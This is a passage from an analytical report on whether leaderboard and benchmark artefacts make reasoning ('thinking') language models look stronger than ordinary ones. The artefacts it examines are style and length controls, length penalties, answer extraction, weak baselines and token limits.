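Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If the normalisation divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer beats an otherwise equal one about 56% of the time. That is a modest advantage in a single vote, but it equals about 43 points on the usual rating scale, enough to reorder closely matched models. With all the controls on, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

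The coefficients also show how easily this kind of regression can attribute an effect to the wrong variable. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times its value with length included. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the list coefficient reflected some of the effect of length. If better answers tend to be longer, the length coefficient will also reflect some of the effect of quality, because the regression doesn't control for quality.

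Arena has kept the method but doesn't apply it everywhere. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the leaderboard for models that search the web went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026, Arena added two more variables for battles that begin in the middle of a conversation. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. *Text style control is out of sync*, by andreferretti, pointed out that Arena's style-controlled table for text lacked Gemini Flash 3.5, and a maintainer then added the model by hand.

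Style also includes qualities that token and heading counts don't measure, such as a confident or friendly tone. Arena has tried a similar control for sentiment, though positive answers may also be better ones.

### Thinking models with the controls on and off

The best direct comparison is Scale AI's Showdown leaderboard, which includes three Claude models both with and without extended thinking. Its voters favoured longer responses. A response 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Scale AI controls for length, Markdown and loading time, and reports each model's rank under different controls. Models share a rank when their ratings are too close to separate.

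| Model | No controls | Length only | Markdown only | Loading time only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 6 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 7 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

Without controls, the thinking version ties with the ordinary version in two pairs and trails in the third. With a control for length alone, it trails in all three pairs, which suggests that longer answers had been raising its rating. With all three controls, it trails by 26 to 42 rating points, so voters would prefer the ordinary version about 54–56% of the time if the two answers matched in style.

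The regression doesn't show that thinking made the answers worse. Loading time is a questionable control because thinking itself makes a model slower to respond. Scale AI found that voters tended to prefer the slower response, and suggests that they may associate a longer wait with more careful work. But if thinking produced better answers, some of the improvement could appear in the regression as an effect of loading time. The length-only column avoids this problem, although controlling for length may also remove some of the benefit of thinking from the estimate.

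Style does not always help thinking models. OpenAI's o3 often answered without Markdown, and controlling for Markdown alone raised it from 9th to 5th. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another thinking model, wrote some of the longest answers and fell from 1st to 4th when Scale AI controlled for length. Whether a model's rank rises or falls under these controls depends on how its developer trained it to present answers.

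Thinking models do better when the questions are hard. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* used style-controlled ratings from December 2025 to compare 42 thinking models with 97 others on general and expert prompts. The median expert advantage was +15 points for thinking models and −9 for the others. A 24-point difference would raise a thinking model's win rate in an even contest from 50% to about 53%. The effect is small, but the length and formatting that Arena measures can't easily explain it, because the ratings already control for them.

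The age of the models might explain it, though. The group without thinking includes many older or smaller systems, such as GPT-4o and Google's open Gemma models, which did badly on expert prompts for reasons that may have little to do with thinking. In a closer comparison, between two versions of Claude Opus 4.5, the opposite happened. The version without thinking gained 85 points on expert prompts, while the thinking version gained 52. Expert prompts also make up only 5.5% of all prompts on Arena, so even a large advantage on them would barely change an overall ranking.

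### Does the correction remove too much?

All these regressions are open to the objection that length can be a mediator. If a model scores higher because its longer answers contain more useful content, correcting for length removes credit for that content. LMSYS accepts this objection and calls its analysis observational. Dubois and colleagues also list as a limitation their assumption that one wants to compare models as if their answers were equally long.

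A stress test by Dubois and colleagues shows how badly a regression that corrects for length can go wrong. They cut most of a GPT-4 model's outputs to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, as expected for mostly useless answers. A simple length correction raised it to 25.9%, because bad answers were now always short and the regression attributed their losses to their length. Dubois and colleagues then added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient small, which reduced the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

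A milder version of this problem could arise for thinking models even though nobody truncates their answers. AlpacaEval's regression estimates φ separately for each model, from how that model's results vary across instructions. If a model writes at length mainly when it has something useful to add, φ will be too large and the correction too strong. Length-controlled rankings could then place the model too low.

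One way to reduce length bias is to compare answers of similar length instead of estimating the effect of length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu et al., 2024) introduces AdapAlpaca, which pairs each response with a reference answer from the same length range. A long answer is therefore compared with another long answer, so the judge has little difference in length to respond to, and useful content still counts in full.

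Length matching compares a thinking model's long answers with long references and an instruct model's short answers with short ones, so the two win rates may not be comparable. If a model's advantage is that it writes long answers when questions need them, matching removes that advantage too. Simpler forms of matching can also be unstable. Dubois and colleagues tested one that averages two win rates, one for instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline and one for those where it wrote less. It agreed with Arena slightly better than the ordinary win rate did, at 0.95, but the truncation trick raised the resulting score by 40.8 points, because one of the two groups can contain very few answers.

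Deliberately changing answer length while keeping the model and questions fixed gives better evidence than any of these adjustments. In 2024, LMSYS listed randomised trials of this kind as future work. OpenAI now does something similar for its health benchmarks.

### Length penalties in OpenAI's health tests

HealthBench scores open-ended answers to health questions against a list of criteria. A longer answer can meet more of them, so length can raise the score even if the grader has no taste for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a correction based on running several OpenAI models at different verbosity settings and fitting a straight line to the effect of length on the score. The adjusted score is:

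Adjusted score = raw score − c × (length − 2,000) / 500

Length is the number of characters in the final response, so hidden reasoning doesn't count. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters receive a bonus. The penalty c is 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on its hard subset, 1.47 on HealthBench Professional (which covers clinicians' uses), and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus.

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) gives raw and adjusted scores for five models. On HealthBench the penalty changes which one comes first:

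| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | 55.8 |

With the length penalty, Terra's raw lead of 3.1 points over Sol on HealthBench disappears, and Astra moves from third to first. The differences are small, and OpenAI warns that HealthBench is approaching a ceiling beyond which scores mostly reflect noise. On HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI considers more informative, the five models finish in the same order with or without the penalty. Astra leads Sol by 4.1 points before the penalty and 4.2 after it.

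The August results include a comparison closer to the one between instruct and thinking models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which lets users choose how much effort it spends on a response, replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. OpenAI reports that Sol scored 15.9 points higher than Instant on HealthBench Professional before the length adjustment and 15.6 points higher after it, so answer length explains almost none of the gain. But Sol is also newer and more capable, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from thinking.

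OpenAI varied verbosity within the same models, so its estimate is less affected by the possibility that better models may write more. But a model on a more verbose setting adds useful content as well as padding, and the fitted line includes the value of both. With the length penalty, an extra 500 characters improve a model's adjusted HealthBench score only if they add more than 2.99 points to its raw score. This is sensible for a chatbot whose users have limited time, but it doesn't separate points gained through knowledge from points gained through wordiness.

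### When there is an answer key

Grader preference is unlikely to be the main reason thinking models score higher, because their lead is clearest on mathematics benchmarks with an answer key. MathArena uses a language model to compare final answers with the key, but grading errors are too rare to matter much. Even if every error had favoured thinking models, it would have raised their scores by only about a third of a point on average, although the errors could be concentrated in a few models. By comparison, Olmo 3's larger thinking model led Gemma 3 27B by 55 points on AIME 2025.

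The judge in the 2026 steering experiment was less exact. It agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which implies that they disagreed on at most about 6% of answers if both passed similar shares overall. Even if all the errors went in the same direction, they could create a gap of only a few points, not 20 or 30.

The risk is greater when a judge has to grade a mathematical answer without an answer key. It must then solve the problem itself or rely on the explanation, and a fluent explanation of a wrong answer may persuade it. Proofs written in ordinary language are even harder to grade, because the judge must assess the whole argument instead of comparing a final number. It can't ignore presentation, since a tersely written step may look like a missing one. On such tests, a thinking model's more explanatory style could earn it undeserved marks, or lose it marks if a strict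 judge finds more to object to in a longer argument. Formal proofs in a language such as Lean avoid this problem because a program checks every step, and explanatory comments don't affect whether the proof passes.

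## Do answer formats and length limits distort the comparison?

Grading against an answer key removes the grader's taste from the score, but the model still has to give its answer in a form the grading program recognises, and before it runs out of tokens. Base models often fail to use a recognised form, so later training raises scores partly by teaching the format. Thinking models are more likely to run out of tokens, so a tight limit can hide their lead or even reverse it.

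### When a base model isn't answering the question

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that a base model's wrong answer may be a plausible continuation of the text rather than an attempt at the right answer. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer to explain the mistake. After "Answer:", a base model may therefore write "C" and then explain why C is incorrect, while a program that reads only the letter records C as its choice. Telling the model to answer correctly doesn't rule this out, because a text can contain that instruction and still show a mistake.

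A base model may also keep writing after its answer. If it invents a second question and answers it, a program that takes the last number in the text will grade the second answer instead of the first. Chan and colleagues call the general problem the "instruction-following confound". It affects instruct models much less, because they are trained on instructions followed by successful responses.

They tested 13 base models on pairs of short arguments, with 7,600 prompts of each kind. In one prompt, the premises were that if Ann had lunch then Sam made dinner, and that Ann had lunch, so it follows that Sam made dinner. The other kept the first premise but changed the second to Sam made dinner, from which nothing follows about Ann. Most of the models completed both kinds the same way, naming the person mentioned only once and repeating what the first premise had stated about them. This gave a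 valid conclusion in the first case and an invalid one in the second.

The experiment shows that a base model can produce correct conclusions by following a pattern in the wording. It doesn't show that the models weren't trying to reason, since people who make a real effort make the same mistake about Ann. It also doesn't measure how often the confound affects a mathematics benchmark.

Chan and colleagues treat steering as a possible way to control for this confound. If it does, some of the bias vector's benefit in the steering experiment may have come from getting the base model to treat the prompt as a problem to solve, rather than from improving its style or reasoning. But the unsteered model already got most of the problems right, so it was usually answering them.

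The effect of answer format seems to vary widely between base models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured many small models under one setup. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% as a base model and 57.5% as an instruct model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics-focused base model of the same size, scored 51.7%. The 54-point gain from base to instruct looks too large to come only from mathematics learned in instruct training, and much of it probably reflects base-model responses that never took the form of an answer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored 64.6%, only 12.5 points below its instruct version.

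A comparison can be unfair even when every model gets the same prompt. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruct models lost accuracy without their chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's. Some base models do better when given only the question.

### Answers the program can't find

Extraction rules can also miss answers in proper responses, often when models explain their answers. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, tested eight small instruct models on MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning without specifying an answer format, and a second prescribed a format such as "Answer: C". A program that searched for set phrases found no answer in 8.2% of responses to the first prompt, compared with 0.6% for the second.

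Scoring with the search program hid the benefit of step-by-step reasoning. By its scores, the models averaged 57.6% with step-by-step reasoning and 57.7% without it. When a language model trained to extract answers read the same responses, the averages were 60.3% and 58.0%. The extraction model also made more mistakes on free-form reasoning than on answers in the prescribed form. One version's agreement with human readers (Cohen's kappa) fell from 0.98 to 0.90, while the search program's fell from 0.98 to 0.84.

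The choice of extraction rule can also change how thinking models rank. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied five extraction rules to the responses of five thinking models on MMLU, the original version of the same benchmark. Qwen3-8B came first under the strictest rule and Qwen3-14B under a more tolerant version of it. The models sometimes boxed the text of an option instead of its letter, and some rules failed to extract those answers.

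Jo and colleagues then showed each model the question and its own response, followed by "Answer:", and had it restate its answer with thinking off. This raised scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best rule for each model. Some of the gain could come from models changing their answers when asked again. But in 300 cases they checked where the two methods disagreed, the restated answer matched a human reading of the trace far more often than the rule's answer did.

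Answer extraction can also lower an instruct model's score. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight models on several benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. In 7.0% of its responses, Gemma-3-12B, an instruct model, gave something other than one of the four letters, typically a calculated value. The thinking models did so in at most 0.6%. Leaving out such responses raises Gemma's accuracy from 35.9% to 38.6%, still far below the 61% of Olmo's 32-billion-parameter thinking model.

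Extracting answers with a reasonable rule shifts scores by a few points in either direction. Base models can lose far more, as the 12-point change in Nasvytis's replication showed.

### Baselines that were too low

A training method looks better if researchers underestimate the model they started from. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning and compared their starting scores with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when measured properly. Chandak and colleagues list the likely causes as poor prompt formats, weak answer parsing, unsuitable sampling settings and unequal output limits. They argue that a gain is not evidence of new reasoning ability if better settings can produce it without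 training.

One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, shows how much this can matter. It reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 28.8 points on MATH-500 when trained with rewards for correct answers, and 16.4 when rewarded for format alone. The paper put the model at about 49% before this training, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured it at 64.3%. The model rewarded for format therefore finished at about 65%, roughly its score before training when measured better. The model rewarded for correct answers finished at about 78%, 13 or 14 points higher.

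That subtraction isn't quite fair, because better settings might also raise the trained models' scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues avoided this problem by running the base and trained models with the same settings. Three other versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by reinforcement learning beat the base model by 12 to 15 points on MATH-500. So for this model, about half of a reported 29-point gain looks real.

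Small benchmarks add a good deal of noise. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, and changing only the hardware moved one model's score by up to 8 points. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, averaged 32 runs per model under matched settings and compared the results with the published scores. Their results for AIME 2024 include:

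| Model | Reported | Re-measured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7% | 30.9% | −15.8 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3% | 31.5% | −7.9 |
| Polaris-7B | 72.6% | 66.5% | −6.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1% | 38.5% | −4.6 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6% | 77.3% | −1.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0% | 51.6% | +1.6 |

The two models whose scores hardly changed already had published scores averaged over 32 or 64 runs. Tu and colleagues warn that the published figures use different metrics, so the last column doesn't measure error alone. Still, independent tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues support the result for Open-RS3. They got 29.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs, so a single run under their settings would be very unlikely to score 46.7%. They measured its starting model at 28.7%, and the one-point gain is well within the variation between runs.

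However, Open-RS3 began as a thinking model, so we can infer little from its case about the lead of thinking models over ordinary ones. That lead remains large under the stricter measurement. In the same standardised tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, averaged 12.3% on AIME 2024 and 7.3% on AIME 2025. OpenThinker2, a model of the same size trained on the traces of a stronger model, averaged 53.0% and 41.0%.

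Better settings can't correct for test problems that were in a model's training data. Tu and colleagues gave base models only the first 80% of each problem's text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered 58.0% of MATH-500 correctly, not much below the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured with the full text. On AIME 2025, released after the model, it got none right. Memorisation is the most likely explanation for much of the difference, although AIME is also harder and the end of a routine problem can be easy to guess. Qwen2.5-32B, the base model in the steering experiment, scored 60.0% on MATH-500 in this test. Memorised answers could make the base model look too strong or let later training raise the score by improving recall, so they don't clearly favour either side.

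### Answering more of the questions

A benchmark usually scores a missing answer as wrong, so a model can raise its score by declining fewer questions. Suppose an instruct model answers 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 100 right, for a score of 10%. A thinking model also gets 100 of those 500 right, but it answers the other 500 too and gets 40 of them right. It scores 14%, even though it was no more accurate on the questions both models answered.

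Tu and colleagues found a similar pattern on a test of factual questions. They counted the responses with no extractable answer and compared accuracy on the questions that every model in the group had attempted.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (thinking) | 76 | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (instruct) | 480 | 27.5% |
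| DeepSeek-R1 (thinking) | 81 | 34.6% |

The thinking version of Qwen attempted over 2,400 more questions than the non-thinking version but was no more accurate on the questions both answered, so any lead in its overall score came from answering more often. DeepSeek-R1 also skipped far fewer questions than DeepSeek-V3, but it was 7 points more accurate on the questions both answered, so only part of its lead could come from extra attempts. The count of skipped questions includes both refusals and answers that the program failed to find, so it reflects format as well as abstention.

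Extra attempts help most when a guess has a fair chance of being right, as on a test with four options. They help very little on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

### When the trace runs out of room

Output limits usually work against the thinking model. In most setups the trace and the final answer share one allowance, so a long trace can use it up before the answer begins. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, write the thinking model's accuracy under a limit of b tokens as

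Accuracy(b) = F(b) · a₁ + (1 − F(b)) · a₂

where F(b) is the share of responses that finish within the limit, a₁ is the accuracy of the finished responses and a₂ is the accuracy of those cut off. The formula is only an average over finished and unfinished responses, but it shows where the loss comes from. With a limit of 512 tokens on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B finished 37.4% of its responses with thinking on. It got 99.0% of these right, compared with 31.8% of the rest, where the program had to salvage an answer from an unfinished trace. The total is 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8, or 56.9%.

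With thinking off, the same model scored 93.1% under the same limit and used 152 tokens on average. If finished responses stayed 99.0% accurate and unfinished ones 31.8%, the thinking mode would have to finish about 91% of its responses to match that score, since (93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8) ≈ 0.91. It caught up when the limit was 2,048 tokens. Larger models can lose more because they write longer traces. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B still scored only 87.5% on these grade-school problems with thinking on, compared with 98.0% with thinking off.

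On harder problems, the length limit can decide which mode appears better. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores on MATH-500. The results for the two lower limits come from Nie and colleagues, and those for the highest come from Althoubi.

| Output limit (tokens) | Thinking off | Thinking on | Lead of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 68.4% | 54.8% | −13.6 |
| 4,096 | 68.6% | 71.0% | +2.4 |
| 32,768 | 84.5% | 95.7% | about +11 |

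Raising the limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens added 16 points with thinking on and almost nothing with it off. The 16-point gain is much too large to be chance, but the lead at 4,096 tokens could be, since it is only 12 problems out of 500 in a single run. At 32,768 tokens the lead is clear. That row comes from a different setup, with eight sampled responses per problem and another grading program, which probably explains most of the rise with thinking off. Non-thinking responses averaged only 684 tokens at the 4,096-token limit, so few of them could have needed more room.

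A researcher who stopped at a limit of 2,048 tokens would conclude that thinking makes this model worse at mathematics. The 2025 steering experiment may have had the same problem to a lesser degree, given its low score for QwQ-32B.

A cut-off response can score lower than a direct answer. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on mathematics problems with limits set at a percentage of their usual output. At 50%, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% when it reasoned step by step and 53% when it had to answer without written reasoning. Grok 4.1 was an exception, scoring 83% with step-by-step reasoning at 10% of its usual length. Each limit was a percentage of what the model normally wrote in that condition, so the two conditions had different token limits. The comparison therefore shows how much cutting off each kind of response lowers its score, but not which kind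 scores higher at a given number of tokens.

Su and colleagues suggest that unfinished reasoning actively misleads the model, but a test by Nie and colleagues supports a simpler explanation, that the model often hasn't reached an answer yet. The test used 106 harder MATH-500 problems on which Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces had hit a 1,024-token limit. Extracting answers directly from the cut-off responses gave 10.4% accuracy. Passing the same traces to the model's non-thinking mode, with a separate 256 tokens for the answer, gave 35.8%. The unfinished traces evidently contained useful work, although the second pass also gave the model room to do a little more.

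Generous token limits prevent most, but not all, responses from being cut off. Althoubi tested eight models with a limit of 32,768 tokens and found that each hit it in fewer than 1% of responses to MATH-500. On AIME problems, thinking models hit it in 7.9–11.4% of responses and the others in 0.3–6.8%. A model can also hit the limit more often with thinking off. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B did so in 2.3% of responses with thinking off and 0.2% with it on.

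Even with an 11% truncation rate, the thinking model probably lost fewer than 11 points to truncation, because the problems with the longest traces tend to be the hardest. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer responses were more often wrong even when they finished well short of the limit, so many of the truncated ones would probably have been wrong anyway.

### Which way the errors push

The direction of the bias depends mainly on which models a researcher compares. A thinking model's measured lead over a base model is likely to be too large, because the base model loses marks for format and researchers have often tested it under poor settings. Abstentions can inflate a thinking model's lead over an instruct model on factual questions, while a tight output limit shrinks that lead. Rigid extraction rules also tend to shrink it when they fail on free-form reasoning, though Gemma's results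 on GPQA-Diamond are a counterexample.

None of these errors is large enough to explain the lead on hard mathematics. With the 32,768-token limit, Althoubi found that Qwen3-8B scored 72.2% on 90 AIME problems with thinking on and 19.4% with it off. The program found an answer in 92.2% of responses with thinking on and 94.0% with it off. Counting every missing answer as correct with thinking off and wrong with it on would shrink the gap only from 53 points to 47. Both modes used the same weights, so differences in training data can't explain the gap either. But the thinking responses were also much longer, averaging about 16,000 tokens compared with about 5,000 with thinking off.

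## Does extra length help when the reasoning stays the same?

The extra text that Qwen3-8B wrote with thinking on might have raised its AIME score regardless of what the text said. Testing this requires long and short responses that contain the same reasoning. In the experiments that come closest, extra words usually add between zero and a few percentage points, which is far too little to explain a 53-point lead.

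### Why longer traces are more often wrong

A simple comparison of long and short responses suggests that extra length lowers accuracy. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 responses per question from four thinking models. For each question, they excluded unfinished traces and compared the shortest, the longest and one picked at random. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

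| Model | Shortest trace | Random trace | Longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The gap between the shortest and longest traces reaches 34.5 points, but this doesn't mean that the extra text caused the errors, because models write more when they are struggling. QwQ-32B averaged about 8,400 tokens on the third of questions it found easiest and 22,300 on the hardest third. On the middle third, its correct traces averaged 14,800 tokens and its wrong ones 21,600. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "however" as signs of backtracking, and found that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used them an average of 95 times in correct traces and 352 times in wrong ones. An attempt that starts badly needs more correction,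 which may be why wrong traces are longer. Comparing traces for the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but not for how well each attempt happened to go.

Very short traces can also be less accurate. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten responses per question from two 1.5-billion-parameter thinking models on two benchmarks. In three of the four combinations, accuracy peaked at the second- or fourth-shortest response and then declined. Across all questions, the correlation between length and accuracy ranged from −0.16 to −0.72. The output limit probably inflated the strongest of these correlations. Wrong answers on the MATH benchmark averaged over 6,000 tokens with a limit of about 8,000, so many of them may have been cut off.

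Hassid and colleagues also tried changing length through training. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same 1,000 problems, each with ten reasoning traces from QwQ-32B. One copy was trained on the shortest trace for each problem, one on a random trace and one on the longest. They averaged 57.9%, 56.3% and 56.0% respectively on the mathematics competitions. Training on longer traces did not raise scores, but this is a weak test of length because the trained models' own traces differed in length by only about 8%.

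### The same plan at two lengths

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, dealt with much of this problem by comparing responses that solve a question in the same way. They sampled 25 models repeatedly and paired short responses with ones that followed the same plan but were at least 1.5 times as long. For instance, two responses might set up the same equation and solve it by the same method, one in five lines and the other in fifteen. The model wrote both responses itself, so neither contained text it would be unlikely to write.

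An LLM judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, decided whether the plans matched. It read the responses with their numbers masked, so it had to compare methods, not results. On GSM8K, a program first checked that both responses performed the same arithmetic operations with the same dependencies between them. That program doesn't work on the more symbolic problems in MATH-500, so the judge decided alone on that dataset. Wang and Reid therefore had a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, repeat the task on 6,065 pairs, including every pair in which one response was right and the other wrong.

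For Qwen3-4B with thinking on, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252. Among responses that followed the same plan, longer ones were about as accurate as shorter ones. The table shows the pooled difference in accuracy on MATH-500 (longer response minus shorter), in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Models | Plans matched by Qwen3-Next-80B | Plans matched by Claude Opus 4.8 |
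|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Distill models | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Independently trained thinking models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models without thinking | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

Extra length did not help the independently trained models, which include Qwen3, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, gpt-oss and models that other groups distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It did help DeepSeek's own R1-Distill models, but not copies that other groups trained from the same base models with the same teacher and recipe. Wang and Reid conclude that the benefit is peculiar to the weights DeepSeek released. The benefit is also small, and two of the five R1-Distill models show no clear effect individually.

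Length helped some models more on GSM8K, which Wang and Reid ran on about 13 of the models. The longer responses were more accurate by 7.9 points for Mistral-7B and 4.6 points for Qwen3-0.6B with thinking off. These are weak models without a thinking phase, and they may make fewer mistakes when they spell out each step. The MATH-500 result for models without thinking is less certain, because it changes from roughly zero to a 2.4-point loss when Claude Opus 4.8 matches the plans.

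Recent thinking models have little room to improve on MATH-500, so a near-zero effect there is not very surprising. The length difference within each pair is also only guaranteed to be 1.5-fold, far less than the usual difference between thinking models and ordinary ones. Even so, the upper end of the interval for independently trained models is zero. If wordiness were a major cause of their high scores, some gain should have appeared.

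### What the extra text contains

A longer response may include a check that a shorter one with the same plan lacks. Wang and Reid had a language model label what the extra text did, without showing it which response was correct. The ten labels separated elaboration and restatement from checks, such as substituting an answer back into the problem. The researchers then compared pairs in which only the longer response was correct with pairs in which only the shorter one was.

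Elaboration and restatement were no more common when the longer response won than when it lost, in any group of models. Checking was more common in wins for the R1-Distill models. For the independently trained models, this was true of only one of the two kinds of check. A second labeller agreed, and two word-frequency analyses that used no language model gave results in the same direction.

This is good evidence that restatement doesn't explain the wins, but weaker evidence that checking does, because a successful check may be easier to write when the solution is already sound. If checking does help, something else must offset it in the independently trained models, because their longer responses lost at least as often as they won. Some of those losses may come from responses that grew long because a calculation went wrong, which can happen even when the responses share a plan.

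### The attempts that matched plans leave out

Comparing only responses that follow the same plan also excludes much of what a thinking model might gain from a long trace. If a model tries one method, fails and switches to another, the trace gets longer because the reasoning has changed. A short response that uses the second method from the start follows a different plan, so the two shouldn't be paired. Some problems may be solvable only after a long search. No short response to these problems would reach the successful plan, so they would contribute nothing to the estimate.

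Matched pairs can capture rechecking of the same approach, but not fresh attempts at the problem. This could be a large omission, since most of the text in the traces that Rodionov and colleagues analysed came after the first candidate answer. The near-zero result is therefore strong evidence that a thinking model's lead doesn't come from wordiness, but we can learn very little from it about whether the model benefits from thinking for longer.

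### Rewriting the same calculation

In their second experiment, Wang and Reid controlled the content more tightly. They took a model's reasoning trace for a problem and rewrote it into concise and verbose versions that were meant to contain the same calculations in the same order. The model then read the question and one version, and gave an answer. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMo-2-7B on eight benchmarks.

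In one GSM8K item from the paper's appendix, a boy has 6 toys, buys 8 more, gives away 5 and then doubles what remains. The concise version of the reasoning has three lines: 6 + 8 = 14, 14 − 5 = 9, and 9 × 2 with the result left blank. The verbose version describes the same steps in full sentences. Before showing either version to the model, the researchers replaced every number in it with a placeholder, including numbers written as words. The question kept its numbers. The prompt ended with "The answer is", and the model had to work out 18 instead of copying it.

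Masking the numbers leaves the concise version with less information than the verbose one, even though both contain the same calculation. The concise version becomes placeholders joined by arithmetic signs, while the verbose one still describes the boy giving toys away and doubling the rest. When Wang and Reid masked more aggressively, the benefit of verbosity grew by a median factor of 3.24 on four mathematics benchmarks. They interpret this as evidence that the structure of the prose matters, but acknowledge that masking leaves the concise version nearly uninformative, which could explain the increase without any benefit from style.

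The table shows the difference in percentage points between the verbose and concise versions, using rewrites that an LLM judge accepted as equivalent to the original.

| Benchmark | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +2.7 | +1.4 | −1.9 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | +6.9 | +2.5 | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | +1.4 | +0.2 | −3.2 | −0.6 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | +2.7 | +2.0 | −0.4 | +2.8 |
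| AQuA (algebra) | 0.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 | +0.7 |
| Joining letters | +27.6 | +3.0 | +4.7 | +4.0 |
| Tracking coin flips | +2.6 | −2.1 | −20.6 | +16.4 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | −2.6 | +2.3 | −2.3 | +5.7 |

When verbosity helped, it usually added 1 to 4 points. The main exceptions are outside mathematics, where the coin-flip results for two Qwen models were large and in opposite directions. OLMo's 6.9-point gain on MATH-500 is the largest on a mathematics benchmark, and it is about half the gain the bias vector gave Qwen2.5-32B on the same problems. The models and methods differ, but this gap makes it somewhat more likely that the vector changed more than verbosity.

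Wang and Reid report that 25 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark favour verbosity under at least one of two validators. This is a generous test. Both validators apply to 20 combinations, and only the LLM judge applies to the other 12. If verbosity had no effect and the two validators gave independent results, about 0.75 × 20 + 0.5 × 12 = 21 combinations would pass by chance. A stricter test counts only combinations that show a gain under both validators, and 12 of the 20 pass it.

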